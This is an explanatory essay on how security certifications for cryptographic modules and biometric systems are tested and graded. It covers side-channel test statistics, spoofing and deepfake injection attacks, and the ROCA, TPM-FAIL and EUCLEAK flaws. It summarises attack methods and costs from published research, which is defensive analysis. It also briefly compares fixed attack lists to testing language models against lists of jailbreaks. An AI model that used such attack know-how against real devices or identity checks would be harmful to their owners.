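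The tester measures the hardness of a hard coating at the lowest and highest temperatures at which the vendor intends the module to be used, stored or shipped. This should catch a coating that softens in a hot warehouse. But the tester compares the result with the vendor's own specification, and a thief can heat the module well beyond the vendor's range.

Tamper-evidence tests depend more on the tester's skill. NIST's *Test Evidence Workstream* sorts the tests into reviewing documents, inspecting source code, running the module and testing it physically. The project excluded physical tests, such as checking whether someone can remove a tamper-resistant sticker without leaving evidence. The result depends on the person's tools, patience and experience with adhesives. A pass is therefore a small claim about the grade of attacker the sticker can resist, but that grade isn't stated.

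### Side-channel tests and their budget

A side channel is information that a device gives away through, for example, its power consumption, electromagnetic emissions or timing. ISO/IEC 17825 describes how to test for such leaks at Levels 3 and 4. Unlike the feature requirements, its first edition, from 2016, limited the resources a tester could use. Whitnall and Oswald, in *A Critical Analysis of ISO 17825*, list the limits:

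| | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Measuring time per test | 6 hours | 24 hours |
| Total measuring time | 72 hours | 288 hours |
| Data processing | Averaging to reduce noise | Spectrum analysis, and attempts to align the measurements in time |

These limits look like a cap on an attacker's resources. A Level 4 module must withstand ten times as many measurements as a Level 3 module, and better processing of the data.

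An American certificate does not by itself show that a laboratory ran these tests. ISO/IEC 19790 now refers to ISO/IEC 17825 in an annex, but NIST replaces that annex with its own document, Schaffer's *CMVP Approved Non-Invasive Attack Mitigation Test Metrics* (2020). A 2021 revision was still a draft in November 2025.

Testers who follow ISO/IEC 17825 check whether the measurements depend on secret data, rather than trying to extract the key. They use statistical tests that the company Cryptography Research proposed in 2011. In one test, the module encrypts the same input many times and then encrypts random inputs. Each measurement is a trace, a series of readings taken during one encryption. At every point in the trace, the tester compares the average reading for the fixed input with the average for the random ones. A statistically significant difference suggests that information is leaking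 at that point. The tester repeats the comparison on fresh data, and the module fails if both rounds show a difference at the same point and in the same direction.

With this approach, testers no longer have to work through a growing list of attacks. If the averages don't depend on the secret, no attack that relies on those averages can work, including attacks nobody has invented yet. A test as repeatable as a checklist would then support a guarantee about unlisted attacks.

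### The statistical critique

Whitnall and Oswald concluded that the test can fail secure modules and pass leaky ones.

They began with false alarms. The 2011 proposal used a threshold at which a single comparison gives a false alarm about once in 100,000 times. ISO/IEC set the rate at 5 in 100. If α is this rate, the probability that both rounds give a false alarm at a particular point, in the same direction, is α²/2. For a trace with *m* independent points, the probability of at least one such coincidence is:

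*1 − (1 − α²/2)ᵐ*

With α = 0.05, the probability that a perfectly secure module fails is over one half for a trace of 600 points and about 83 percent for one of 1,400. Traces from software can have 100,000 points, and at that length failure is almost certain. With the original threshold, the probability stays close to zero even for traces of several million points.

A stricter threshold would solve this problem, but it makes weak leaks easier to miss. The number of measurements needed to find a leak depends on its strength *d*, which is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of the readings:

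*N = 4(z₁ + z₂)²/d²*

Here *z₁* and *z₂* are constants set by the acceptable rates of false alarms and missed leaks. If both rates are 5 percent, the constants are 1.96 and 1.645, and *N* is about 52/*d*². A leak one-tenth as strong therefore takes a hundred times as many measurements to find.

To see how strong real leaks are, Whitnall and Oswald attacked three devices that they considered easy targets. The weakest leaks that still let them recover part of a key had a *d* of about 0.04. Finding a leak this weak in a single comparison takes about 32,500 measurements, which is more than three times the Level 3 limit but well within the Level 4 limit. A tester has more chances if the module leaks at several points. With 30 leaking points, the Level 3 test would have a 93 percent chance of finding at least one. But this figure assumes the loose threshold that fails secure modules, and at the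 original threshold the Level 3 limit of 10,000 measurements is far too low.

Well-protected hardware leaks much less. Whitnall and Oswald calculated that a leak with a *d* of 0.001 takes about 52 million measurements to find reliably. With the 100,000 allowed at Level 4, a single comparison would detect it less than 4 percent of the time. Determined attackers take many more measurements, and Whitnall and Oswald cite academic attacks that used up to 500 million.

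The test looks for differences in the average at one point at a time, using a single fixed key, so more measurements would not help it find other kinds of leak. Designers often protect a chip by masking, which splits each secret into random parts. An attacker may then have to combine readings from several points or examine their distribution, and the test can miss both kinds of leak.

The critique also undermines the idea that the limits represent an attacker's resources. The tester searches for any leak, while an attacker can target one weakness with a method designed for it and so usually needs fewer measurements. A module that shows no leak in 10,000 measurements may still lose its key to an attacker who takes no more than that. Whitnall and Oswald suspect that the limits are so low because ISO/IEC carried them over from FIPS 140-2, under which testers were supposed to carry out actual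 attacks.

Whitnall and Oswald recommend an easy partial fix, which is to divide the false-alarm threshold by the number of comparisons (the standard Bonferroni correction). In most of their scenarios, this correction and the Level 4 number of measurements were enough to find leaks of 0.04 reliably, even in long traces. They also recommend larger samples, a preliminary round to locate likely leaks, and reports that state the error rates and the weakest leak the test could have found. Even with these changes, a 5 percent false-alarm rate for the whole test would fail one secure module in 20.

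ISO/IEC replaced the 2016 edition with *Testing methods for the mitigation of non-invasive attack classes against cryptographic modules* (2024), which updated the test methods and added an introduction describing their limits. The "push-button" approach gives low to medium assurance, and cannot give high assurance because testers treat the module as a closed box. Attackers with more resources may still succeed against a module that has passed. Tests for leaks that appear only when an attacker combines measurements from several points remain optional.

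ISO/IEC also argues that assurance hardly increases beyond a certain number of measurements. That is true of leaks the method cannot detect, but Whitnall and Oswald's formula shows that more measurements would reveal weaker leaks of the kinds it can detect. The main argument for stopping early is therefore the cost of testing.

### What the checklist gains and what it misses

The main advantage of the checklist is consistency. ISO/IEC's *Test requirements for cryptographic modules* (2025) aims for "a high degree of objectivity" and for the same results in different laboratories. Vendors can read the same document before they apply, so they know what to build. They also have less to dispute with the laboratory than a smartcard developer does. Whitnall and Oswald note that FIPS 140-2 was meant to be cheaper than Common Criteria. NIST's September 2025 guidance on reusing physical test evidence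 may also save vendors some repeated work.

If someone extracts the keys from a module without triggering any of its required defences, the module still has every feature on the list. FIPS 140 has no score for the laboratory to lower, whereas Common Criteria does.

NIST has made one part of the checklist open-ended. Vendors must list the publicly known vulnerabilities associated with their module and show that each one either doesn't affect security or has been dealt with. This covers attacks discovered after the standard was written, if someone has published them and linked them to the module. ISO/IEC warns that conformity is "not sufficient to ensure that a module is secure", and expects data owners to assess the remaining risk.

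## How biometric spoofing tests are graded

Biometric laboratories use both designs. They start from an attacker grade, such as a layman with a day to spare, and use it to choose a short list of attacks. Then they run each attack many times and count how often it succeeds. The certificate is graded by attacker, even though the laboratory has tested only the attacks on the list.

A fingerprint reader or face camera can wrongly accept an attacker in two ways. It may confuse two people, so that a stranger's own face opens the phone. Laboratories measure this with the false accept rate. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that certifies sign-in products, warns in *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) that this rate gives no information about a dedicated attack. The sensor may also accept an artefact, such as a photograph or a silicone finger. Presenting an artefact to the sensor is called a presentation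 attack, and the automatic defence is called presentation attack detection or, in marketing, liveness detection.

### The ISO method

Most laboratories follow ISO/IEC 30107-3, *Biometric presentation attack detection* (current edition 2023). Testers sort artefacts into species. A species covers all artefacts made in the same way from the same materials, whichever person they copy. Gelatine fingerprints of 15 people are one species, and silicone copies of the same fingers are another. Testers present the artefacts repeatedly and report a separate error rate for each species.

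If they are testing only the detector, they calculate the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) for each species *s*:

*APCER(s) = attacks with s that the detector classed as genuine ÷ all attacks with s*

A detector could bring this rate to zero by rejecting everyone. Testers therefore also measure the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) on real users:

*BPCER = genuine presentations classed as attacks ÷ all genuine presentations*

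When they test the whole system, the artefact also has to match the victim's stored record. The measure is then the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR):

*IAPAR(s) = attacks with s that the system accepted ÷ all attacks with s*

To combine the results for several species, testers take the worst result, not the average. ISO/IEC gives an example with ten species. One system stops every attack from nine species and none from the tenth, which makes 90 percent overall. Another stops 85 percent of the attacks from each species. The first system is less secure, because an attacker who learns of the tenth species can get in every time. It would be more secure only if something kept attackers from using that species.

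### Who sets the limits

ISO/IEC 30107-3 defines attack potential, the effort score used in Common Criteria, but it sets no attacker levels or pass marks. The vendor VU Security writes in its glossary entry *ISO/IEC 30107-3* that the industry's most repeated mistake is believing that the standard does set them. iBeta, a commercial testing laboratory, defines the "Level 1" and "Level 2" cited in many product announcements, and FIDO has a different set of levels.

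The figures below for iBeta's Level 2, except the time limit, come from iBeta's *ISO PAD and FIDO Testing Comparison 2022* (2022). The rest come from weaker sources. An unsigned vendor guide, *iBeta Level 3 PAD Certification*, gives the limits for Level 1, and a blog post by another vendor, Unidata's *iBeta Level 3 and the New Standards*, gives the time limits for Levels 2 and 3.

| Level | Time to make the artefact | Skill, equipment and money | What the laboratory tests |
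|---|---|---|---|
| FIDO Level A | up to a day | layman, standard equipment | 6 species, 150 presentations each |
| FIDO Level B | up to a week | proficient person, standard or specialised equipment | 8 species, 150 presentations each |
| FIDO Level C | over a week | experts, specialised or bespoke equipment | no species required |
| iBeta Level 1 | 8 hours | up to $30 per species | 6 species, 150 presentations each; none may succeed |
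| iBeta Level 2 | about 24 working hours | up to $300 per species | 5 species, 750 presentations in all (300 for a whole system); up to 1 percent may succeed |
| iBeta Level 3 | up to seven days | no fixed cost limit | custom-made artefacts |

iBeta introduced Level 3 in 2025, initially for faces only, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta's biometric presentation attack detection testing levels up*.

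FIDO based its levels on a biometric version of the Common Criteria factors but simplified them a good deal. It ignores knowledge of the product and access to it, since anyone can buy a phone and study it, and it doesn't separate identification from exploitation. It also doesn't add up points; a single demanding factor is enough to put an attack in a higher level. For example, a video is Level A if a layman can make it by using cheap software to animate one photograph from social media. If the software needs several pictures or some footage of the victim, the video is Level B, even if making it takes no more time or skill.

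The letters describe attacks, while FIDO's certificates have separate levels, called BioLevels. For a phone or other sign-in device, BioLevel 1 allows each species to succeed up to 15 percent of the time, and BioLevel 2 up to 7 percent. Laboratories test six Level A and eight Level B species for both. A BioLevel 2 product has therefore only withstood the same attacks more often, though a buyer might assume that it withstands a stronger attacker. FIDO has changed the pass marks several times. A draft from January 2018 allowed up to 20 percent for most species and up to 50 percent for the others. FIDO set a single limit of 7 percent in 2020 and added the 15 percent option a year later.

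### From a budget to fourteen recipes

Suppose a vendor wants FIDO certification for a phone that recognises its owner's face. The Level A attacker is a layman who has a day, ordinary equipment and a photograph of the owner from social media. The laboratory chooses six types of fake, called species, that this person could make, such as a print, a picture on a tablet or a cheap animated video. For the Level B attacker it chooses eight more, perhaps including paper masks and longer videos. It must tailor four of these eight to the phone's technology, and FIDO's secretariat approves the selection.

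The laboratory then enrols 15 people and makes one artefact of each of the 14 species for each person, which gives 210 artefacts. Testers present each artefact ten times, for 150 presentations per species and 2,100 in all. At most 10 of a species' 150 presentations may succeed under the 7 percent limit, and 22 under the 15 percent limit. FIDO has a separate programme for remote identity checks, in which a customer's selfie has to match an identity document. That programme applies the 7 percent limit to each species and also limits successes across all species to 4 percent, or 84 of the 2,100.

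Once the laboratory has chosen the species, the attacker's budget no longer affects the test. The same layman with the same day could make many fakes that aren't among the six species tested. ISO/IEC notes that age, thickness, moisture, temperature and mixing ratios all affect how a fake fingerprint performs, so it is easy to define tens of thousands of species from current materials alone. Testing them properly would take hundreds of thousands of presentations, and the results would not carry over to new materials.

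The fourteen species may also be less varied than the number suggests, because FIDO counts each make and model of printer as a separate species. A laboratory could in principle fill much of the Level A list with similar photographs, though the secretariat can object. Testers don't use twins, or fingerprint moulds made by pressing someone's finger into silicone. They also don't have to test any Level C species, which include silicone masks and 3D-printed faces.

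Laboratories must give the vendor the recipes and materials "well in advance of testing". A vendor could therefore tune its detector to the chosen species without making it better at detecting others. Testers may vary how they hold an artefact, but the attacks are otherwise static. ISO/IEC's method also provides for iterative testing to find effective artefacts, which is closer to what a real attacker does.

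Fixed recipes let laboratories run comparable tests. FIDO's secretariat checks that the species are roughly equivalent across laboratories, and testers verify that each artefact is good enough that it might work. Even so, ISO/IEC warns that laboratories may not reproduce each other's error rates. A successful attack shows only that the artefact can work, and a more experienced tester might get a much higher success rate with the same recipe.

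### What 150 presentations can show

Suppose that none of the 150 presentations of a species succeeds. If the true success rate is *p* and the presentations are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)¹⁵⁰. The largest *p* that the result leaves plausible at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this probability 5 percent:

*(1 − p)¹⁵⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/150) ≈ 0.0198*

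A system with a perfect score could therefore still have a true attack success rate as high as about 2 percent. The rule of three, a shortcut, gives almost the same answer, 3/150. If the 300 presentations in iBeta's Level 2 whole-system test are spread evenly, each species gets only 60, and the limit rises to about 5 percent.

Treating the presentations as independent is generous, because testers present each of the 15 artefacts ten times. If a good copy of one person's face nearly always works and a poor copy of another's nearly always fails, ten presentations of one artefact provide little more information than a single presentation. In the extreme case, the laboratory has only 15 independent results, and a perfect score is consistent with a true rate as high as 18 percent. The actual upper limit should be between 2 and 18 percent, depending on how much the artefacts differ.

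When FIDO measures false accepts, it allows for chance by passing a product only if the upper end of an 80 percent confidence interval is below the limit. For presentation attacks, the laboratory compares the observed rate with the limit. If a species succeeds 10 times out of 150, the product passes on it at 6.7 percent, although the true rate could be about 11 percent, even if the attempts are independent. If the true rate is 10 percent, the product has roughly a one in ten chance of passing on that species. FIDO expects vendors to aim well below the limit so that they don't fail by bad luck, which probably makes such cases less common.

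An attacker may also get more than one try. FIDO limits remote identity checks to five transactions, and a phone may allow five tries before it asks for a PIN. If the tries are independent, a 2 percent success rate per try gives the attacker about a 10 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five. At 7 percent per try the chance is 30 percent, and at the 15 percent allowed for BioLevel 1 it is 56 percent.

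These figures apply only to the species that the laboratory tested. If none of the 2,100 presentations succeeded, one could calculate an upper limit of 0.14 percent on the success rate, but only for an attacker who picks at random from the same fourteen recipes. A fifteenth recipe could succeed every time. More presentations would reduce the uncertainty about the fourteen but provide no information about a fifteenth. Tests of language models against lists of jailbreaks have the same problem.

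### Deepfakes that bypass the camera

Deepfakes are videos in which software makes a person appear to do or say something they did not. Someone can play one on a tablet in front of the camera. In August 2023, FIDO added deepfakes made with cheap tools to its lists for Levels A and B. It kept those made with more sophisticated tools at Level C and expects to move attacks between levels as knowledge of them spreads.

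The other way, called an injection attack, is to feed the same video into the system behind the camera, so that the software receives it as if the camera had just recorded it. ISO/IEC's general framework for biometric systems identifies nine points of attack, and the presentation standards cover only the first, the sensor. Injection happens at the second, where the captured data leaves the sensor. A service that checks identities remotely is especially exposed, because the camera belongs to the customer, who may be the attacker.

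A product could therefore pass every presentation test and still accept an injected deepfake. Better presentation tests may have encouraged attackers to switch to injection. In Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard*, Kévin Carta of the testing laboratory CLR Labs explained that good detectors easily recognise a screen held up to the camera, which gives attackers a reason to bypass the camera.

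FIDO excludes injection from its presentation tests. For remote identity checks, it requires vendors to document their protection against injection, and the laboratory checks the documents. This is a feature checklist like those in FIPS 140, although FIDO says future versions may include penetration tests.

### Scoring injection attacks

The European standards body CEN responded first. It approved the specification CEN/TS 18099 in October 2024 for an initial three years, according to iTeh's preview of the document, *Biometric data injection attack detection*. ISO/IEC then used the specification as the starting point for an international standard, ISO/IEC 25456. Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way* describes a joint working group of biometrics and information-security experts who had to reconcile their different approaches. ISO/IEC still listed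 the standard as a working draft in June 2026.

The first draft, ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), combines an attack list with an attacker grade. It distinguishes the injection method, which gets data into the system, from the instrument, the false face or voice being injected. An evaluation at the Substantial level needs at least two methods and ten species of instrument, and takes 25 person-days. At the High level, the minimums are three methods, fifteen species and 30 person-days. Evaluators also have to include methods and species that the product's security target doesn't list. At the Basic level, no one has to attack the product, and the developer can assess it without a laboratory.

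Evaluators score every attack that works, much as they would for a smartcard, with separate points for the first success and for repeating it. Unlike smartcard evaluators, they also score how hard it is to obtain the victim's face or voice and whether a human operator is watching. A total below 10 gets no rating, 10 to 19 is Basic, 20 to 29 Enhanced Basic, 30 to 39 Substantial, and 40 or more High. The product fails if any working attack scores at or below the level the developer claimed.

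Suppose an expert spends three weeks preparing a deepfake attack on a service whose operators watch customers remotely. The expert needs specialised equipment, some restricted information about the product, and footage of the victim that is moderately hard to get.

| Factor | First success | Repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Time (three weeks, then four days) | 6 | 6 |
| Expertise (expert both times) | 5 | 4 |
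| Knowledge of the product (restricted, then none needed) | 2 | 0 |
| Equipment (specialised) | 2 | 4 |
| Access to the product (easy) | 0 | 0 |
| Access to the victim's face (moderate) | 4 | 4 |
| Human operator (watching remotely) | 2 | 3 |
| **Total** | **21** | **21** |

The total of 42 makes this a High attack. A product evaluated at the Substantial level can pass even though the attack works, and the evaluator treats the weakness as a residual risk. If better software later let a proficient person repeat the attack in half a day, repetition would score three fewer points for time and two fewer for expertise. The new total of 37 would fall in the Substantial band, and the product would fail if evaluators assessed it again.

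iBeta began testing against the European specification in June 2026. In Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), a sponsored article, iBeta's David Yambay said the scoring makes the method "a little bit future proof", because an attack's score can fall as technology advances. A list of species has no such adjustment built in, so FIDO has to revise its levels instead.

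The draft's pass rule is also stricter than FIDO's. An attack counts once it has succeeded and the evaluator has reproduced it at least once. A product that a deepfake fooled in 5 percent of tries would pass FIDO's presentation test, but two successes could be enough to fail it under the draft. The test for legitimate users is still statistical. Evaluators run at least 300 legitimate transactions, and the draft recommends that the product reject no more than 15 percent of them.

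The result still depends on what evaluators find in five or six weeks. If they can't get any injection method to work in that time, they don't have to make deepfakes. The product then passes without anyone testing whether it would recognise a deepfake from a better attacker who got in. Yambay counts it as a success whichever part of the system stops the attack. That is reasonable for a complete product, but the missing deepfake test matters if the developer later changes the part that blocked the injection.

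The minimum list may become more specific. Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* reports that experts in the European Association for Biometrics are discussing an internationally recognised minimum list of injection methods to accompany the scores. ETSI TS 119 461, a European specification for identity checks, already requires testing for injection attacks. ISO/IEC plans to publish its own standard in 2027.

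### How costly and how common

The levels give some evidence of the money and effort an attack takes. FIDO rates a deepfake made from one photograph as something a layman can produce in less than a day with standard equipment. iBeta allows its testers $30 in materials for a simple artefact and $300 for a mask. These figures cover only making the false face, and an injection attack also requires a way past the camera. iBeta rates the easier routes, such as software that imitates a webcam, as Substantial attacks.

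The evidence on how often injection attacks happen is much weaker. CEN cites ENISA and government agencies in France, Germany and Spain, but only to show that injection is feasible. Biometric Update and the research firm Goode Intelligence forecast more than 4 billion injection attacks by 2028. That forecast comes from their buyers' guide to detection products, a market in which both firms have a commercial interest, and it doesn't show how many attacks succeed. Yambay named the $25 million deepfake fraud in Hong Kong as the moment when the industry began to take the threat seriously. But the fraudsters deceived an employee on a video call, so the case is evidence of how much a convincing deepfake can earn, not of how often one defeats an automated identity check.

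The case for expecting injection attacks to become common is stronger than the case for any particular number. Someone has to hold each mask or photograph up to a camera, but an attacker who has found a way to inject one video can automate the rest. As with smartcards, a score that adds the difficulty of the first success to the difficulty of repeating it partly hides this difference. In the worked example, better software reduced the total only from 42 to 37, although it cut the time for each further attack from four days to half a day.

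## What happens to a certificate when a new attack appears

Injection attacks have not made any presentation-attack certificate false, since the products presumably still resist masks and photographs as well as they did in laboratory tests. But a bank that relies on such a certificate for remote identity checks now learns less from it.

By contrast, a new attack can prove a graded certificate wrong. Suppose a product is certified as taking an expert at least a month to break, and someone then shows that a proficient person can break it in a weekend. The rating is wrong, but the certificate looks the same and may not expire for years. Buyers will go on trusting it until someone reports the attack and the certification body arranges a re-rating.

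### How the two claims age

| Change | Certificate based on an attack list | Certificate based on an attacker grade |
|---|---|---|
| Someone finds a new attack | Stays true, but leaves out an attack the buyer may face | False if the attack takes less effort than the grade promises |
| A known attack becomes easier | Stays true for a fixed procedure; may become false for an open entry such as "drilling for five minutes" | Becomes false once the effort falls below the grade |
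| More people can carry out an attack | Stays true | Stays true, but more people reach the grade |

A list of attacks can become less useful even if nobody invents a new one. Its writers may have left out an attack because it needed a machine that cost a million euros. If the price later falls to ten thousand, the omission matters, even though every entry on the list is as accurate as before.

It is less obvious when a graded certificate stops being true, because that depends on what the grade measures. If it measures only the effort of carrying out an attack, the certificate was false on the day of issue, because the product already had the weakness, though nobody knew. If it also counts the effort of developing the attack, as the smartcard scale does, the certificate may have been true until someone published the method. The smartcard rules allow for this with a cut-off date for development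 effort, which affects only ratings made after that date.

The points for a skill may not change when more people acquire it. ENISA distinguishes an expert, who can devise and adapt attacks, from a proficient attacker, who can only adjust the kind of settings a tool's user manual describes. An attack therefore scores lower once a manufacturer has built the difficult part into a tool. But the definitions alone don't require a lower score if a thousand more people become experts, or if an AI system supplies the expertise.

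If 200 products have been certified against a list of attacks and the list gains a new one, someone has to run that attack on all 200 before buyers learn anything new about them. If products are instead graded by attacker capability, the certification body can score the attack once on a shared component and then look for every product that contains it. This is quicker, provided the body knows which products those are.

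### ROCA

In January 2017, researchers found a flaw in chips made by Infineon. The chips generated keys for RSA, a widely used encryption and signature method that is secure only if nobody can split a large number into its two prime factors. Infineon's software chose primes with a hidden structure, which made the splitting far easier. According to *ROCA* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017), the flaw had been present since at least 2012 in devices with FIPS 140-2 and Common Criteria certificates. The Common Criteria certificates were at EAL5+, a high evaluation assurance level, which sets requirements for a product's development, testing and resistance to attack.

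An attacker needed only the public key, which owners give out freely, and never had to touch the chip. Nemec and colleagues estimated the computing cost at $40 to $80 for a 1024-bit key and $20,000 to $40,000 for a 2048-bit key. With 1,000 rented machines, a 1024-bit key would take 45 minutes and a 2048-bit key at most 17 days, according to CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2017-023* (2017). Repeating the attack on a 1024-bit key would score perhaps two to four points on the smartcard scale.

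The researchers found the flaw by studying the statistics of many exported keys, without taking a chip apart. Evaluators see design documents that outsiders lack, so limited access does not explain why they missed the flaw. FIPS 140 laboratories also inspect locks, seals and coatings, but the attack involved none of these.

Nemec and colleagues told Infineon about the flaw at the start of February 2017 and went public on 16 October. By then Microsoft, Google, HP, Lenovo and Fujitsu had released updates. The researchers had confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys and thought the real number might be a hundred or a thousand times higher. anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017) recounts that Estonia, whose identity cards used the chips, blocked the affected cards on 3 November and began replacing their certificates (the digital credentials on the cards). Weak keys are easy to recognise, so owners elsewhere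 could check theirs with a free tool from the researchers. The security certificate couldn't help them identify weak keys because it covered the chip model and its software as a whole.

### TPM-FAIL

Two years later, Moghimi, Sunar, Eisenbarth and Heninger broke two trusted platform modules (TPMs), which hold a computer's keys. In *TPM-FAIL*, they measured how long each module took to sign messages and worked out the signing key from the differences. They recovered the key from an STMicroelectronics chip, certified at EAL4+, after fewer than 40,000 measurements. Intel's module, which runs as firmware inside the processor, took about 1,300 measurements and less than two minutes. They also recovered a key over a network by timing 45,000 connections to a server.

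TPM-FAIL was a new example of a timing attack, which cryptographers had known about since 1996. A list with "timing" on it would have included it. The evaluators of the STMicroelectronics chip either did not try this variant or did not take enough measurements to see the effect.

### EUCLEAK

Infineon's chips had another flaw, which went unnoticed for much longer. Roche (2024), of the French security company NinjaLab, showed in *EUCLEAK* that the duration of one step in computing a digital signature depended on a secret number. Roche recorded the chip's electromagnetic emissions and used them to recover the signing key. One affected product was the YubiKey 5, a popular USB device for signing in to online accounts.

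The chips with the flawed software had passed about 80 Common Criteria evaluations between 2010 and 2024. The TPMs among them were certified at AVA_VAN.4 and the others at AVA_VAN.5, the highest level. Roche's attack took a few minutes of measurements on an opened device and about a day of computing, which further engineering could cut to under an hour. The basic equipment cost about €10,000. Roche used a better oscilloscope for the YubiKey, which added about €30,000, but was confident the cheaper one would have been enough.

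A rough score on the smartcard scale shows how far the attack fell below the certified level. This version is generous to Infineon:

| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time (two years with long pauses, then just over a day) | 6 | 4 |
| Expertise (expert both times) | 5 | 4 |
| Knowledge of the product (public) | 0 | 0 |
| Access (fewer than ten devices) | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment (specialised) | 3 | 4 |
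| Special samples (none) | 0 | – |
| **Total** | **14** | **12** |

The attack's score adds up to 26, below the 31 that AVA_VAN.5 requires. Even if evaluators assumed multiple experts in both phases, the total would be only 30. For the TPMs, 26 would just be enough for AVA_VAN.4, but if a proficient person could follow the script, the score would drop to 24 and the TPMs would fail too. Publication lowers the score further once the cut-off date passes. Kondziela (2025) reports in *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* that someone had already asked the security firm NCC Group to reproduce the attack before the end of 2024.

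A product can still be useful after an attack shows that its grade was too high. Roche advised people to keep using their YubiKeys, because criminals steal far more accounts by phishing than by opening devices in a laboratory. Lowering the chip's rating by a level or two could reflect its remaining usefulness, whereas revoking its certificate would leave buyers with no information.

### What the certification body did about EUCLEAK

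Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) had certified most of the affected chips. Roche informed the BSI, the French authority and the manufacturers in April 2024. Infineon had a working patch by late July, and Roche published in September. According to heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack*, the BSI said German identity cards and passports were safe because they did not combine Infineon's chips with the company's cryptographic software.

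The German consultancy Secorvo (2024) reported that the BSI certified three TPM versions with corrected firmware in October 2024. It noted that most other makers of possibly affected products had stayed silent. The BSI was still analysing further products. It explained in heise online's *EUCLEAK* that manufacturers inform their own customers because the chips pass through complex supply chains.

A newly certified product can still include the old software. In slides for a later talk, also called *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2025) listed twelve new certificates and marked nine "Vulnerable ECC Library". One of those chip families received a further certificate in August 2025, at AVA_VAN.5 and valid until August 2030. The certification report (BSI, 2025) lists four versions of the signature software that customers may choose. In the slides, Roche classes three as affected and only the fourth as new.

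The certificate may still be accurate. The BSI's result holds only if developers writing software for the chip follow all of Infineon's security instructions. Infineon may have added instructions for avoiding the problem to the manuals for the three older versions, which date from 26 August 2024, eight days before Roche published. Someone who buys a finished product cannot check this, because Infineon supplies the manuals only to customers and the evaluation report is confidential. A second family on Roche's list received a certificate under the EU scheme in December 2025, again with AVA_VAN.5 (BSI, *EUCC-3087-2025-12-0001*, 2025).

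In most cases, nobody can update the software on chips already in use. Yubico switched to its own cryptographic software in May 2024, but the switch protects only keys sold with the new firmware. According to early reports to heise online, Yubico was refusing to exchange older keys for individual customers.

### How 80 evaluations missed the flaw

If each of the 80 evaluations had an independent 10 percent chance of finding the flaw, the probability that all of them missed it would be 0.9⁸⁰, or about 0.02 percent. If each had a 4 percent chance, the probability would still be only about 4 percent. So either the chance was very small every time, or the evaluations were not independent.

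The evaluations were probably not independent of one another. For the August 2025 certificate, the laboratory reused results from the previous evaluation, which saves money but can also carry an oversight forward. Evaluators also read the same literature, and a second laboratory adds little assurance if it shares the first one's belief that a calculation is safe. Roche quotes earlier researchers who considered this type of calculation safe because nobody had published a side-channel attack on it.

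The 80 misses are weaker evidence about evaluations in general. Before a product goes on sale, manufacturers fix the flaws that evaluators find, so outsiders see only the ones evaluators missed.

### Thousands of certificates

In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) collected the public documents for 1,631 active and 3,725 archived Common Criteria certificates to look beyond individual cases. They built a tool to match each product with entries in the National Vulnerability Database, the American government's catalogue of published flaws. The tool compares product names and requires the manufacturer and version number to agree. When they checked a sample by hand, nearly 90 percent of the matches were correct.

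One study found that some security requirements are associated with fewer and less severe vulnerabilities. This is what one would hope for if certification works, and it is better evidence than a few famous failures. An earlier study covered only products at EAL4+ and above, about 40 percent of the certificates at the time, and matched vulnerabilities by hand.

The correlation does not show that the requirements made the products safer. The database records only flaws that people have found and published, so a product can look clean because nobody has examined it. Every chip affected by EUCLEAK would have counted as free of that flaw until September 2024, for up to 14 years and at the highest level. Researchers can download a certified operating system and probe it much more easily than they can probe a smartcard, whose design documents are confidential. Smartcards also tend to have the highest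 levels. Some of the apparent benefit of those levels may therefore come from the type of product, or from how few people are able to attack it.

Matching by name also introduces errors. About one match in ten is wrong, and the researchers accepted some missed matches to keep the figure that low. One flaw in a shared library may also affect dozens of certificates, which then don't count as separate observations. Levels can also mean different things, depending on the assumptions behind them. Janovsky and colleagues cite a critique of a 2004 Windows certificate, which was issued at EAL4 on the assumption that users were well managed and not hostile.

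The tool may be more useful for repair than for judging certification. It also maps which certified products refer to one another, for example when a payment card contains a certified chip. A certification body that learns of a flaw in the chip could use these references to find the cards that contain it and warn their makers.

### Bits of security

Cryptographers have the clearest resource-based grade. An algorithm has *n* bits of security if the best known attack takes about 2ⁿ basic operations, so each extra bit doubles the work. For elliptic-curve signatures, the kind that EUCLEAK attacked, the best general method takes roughly the square root of the number of possible keys. A 240-bit key therefore gives about

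*√(2²⁴⁰) = 2¹²⁰ operations, or 120 bits of security.*

The BSI sets its threshold at 120 bits of security. Below that, users should check whether the algorithm suits their purpose. According to the BSI's table, elliptic-curve keys meet the threshold at 240 bits or more, while RSA keys need more than 2,800 bits. RSA keys have to be longer because there are much better methods for factoring than for attacking elliptic curves.

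With this unit, one can predict the effect of faster computers. If the computing power a given budget buys doubles every two years, an attacker gains five bits in a decade, and a standards body can plan longer keys in advance. A new method can remove many more bits at once. By convention, a 2048-bit RSA key has 112 bits of security. Nemec and colleagues needed at most 140.8 years on one processor core running at 3 gigahertz to break one of Infineon's:

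*140.8 years × 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds per year × 3 × 10⁹ cycles per second ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ ≈ 2⁶⁴ cycles*

The gap of nearly 50 bits is far too large for the slight difference between a processor cycle and a basic operation to matter. RSA itself was as strong as before, but Infineon's way of choosing primes had removed the difficulty that the 112 bits depended on.

A chip's attacker grade and its bits of security are separate claims, so a buyer has to look up both. When the BSI certified Infineon's chip in 2025, it did not rate the strength of the algorithms, and the chip achieved its attacker grade even for functions with less than 120 bits of security.

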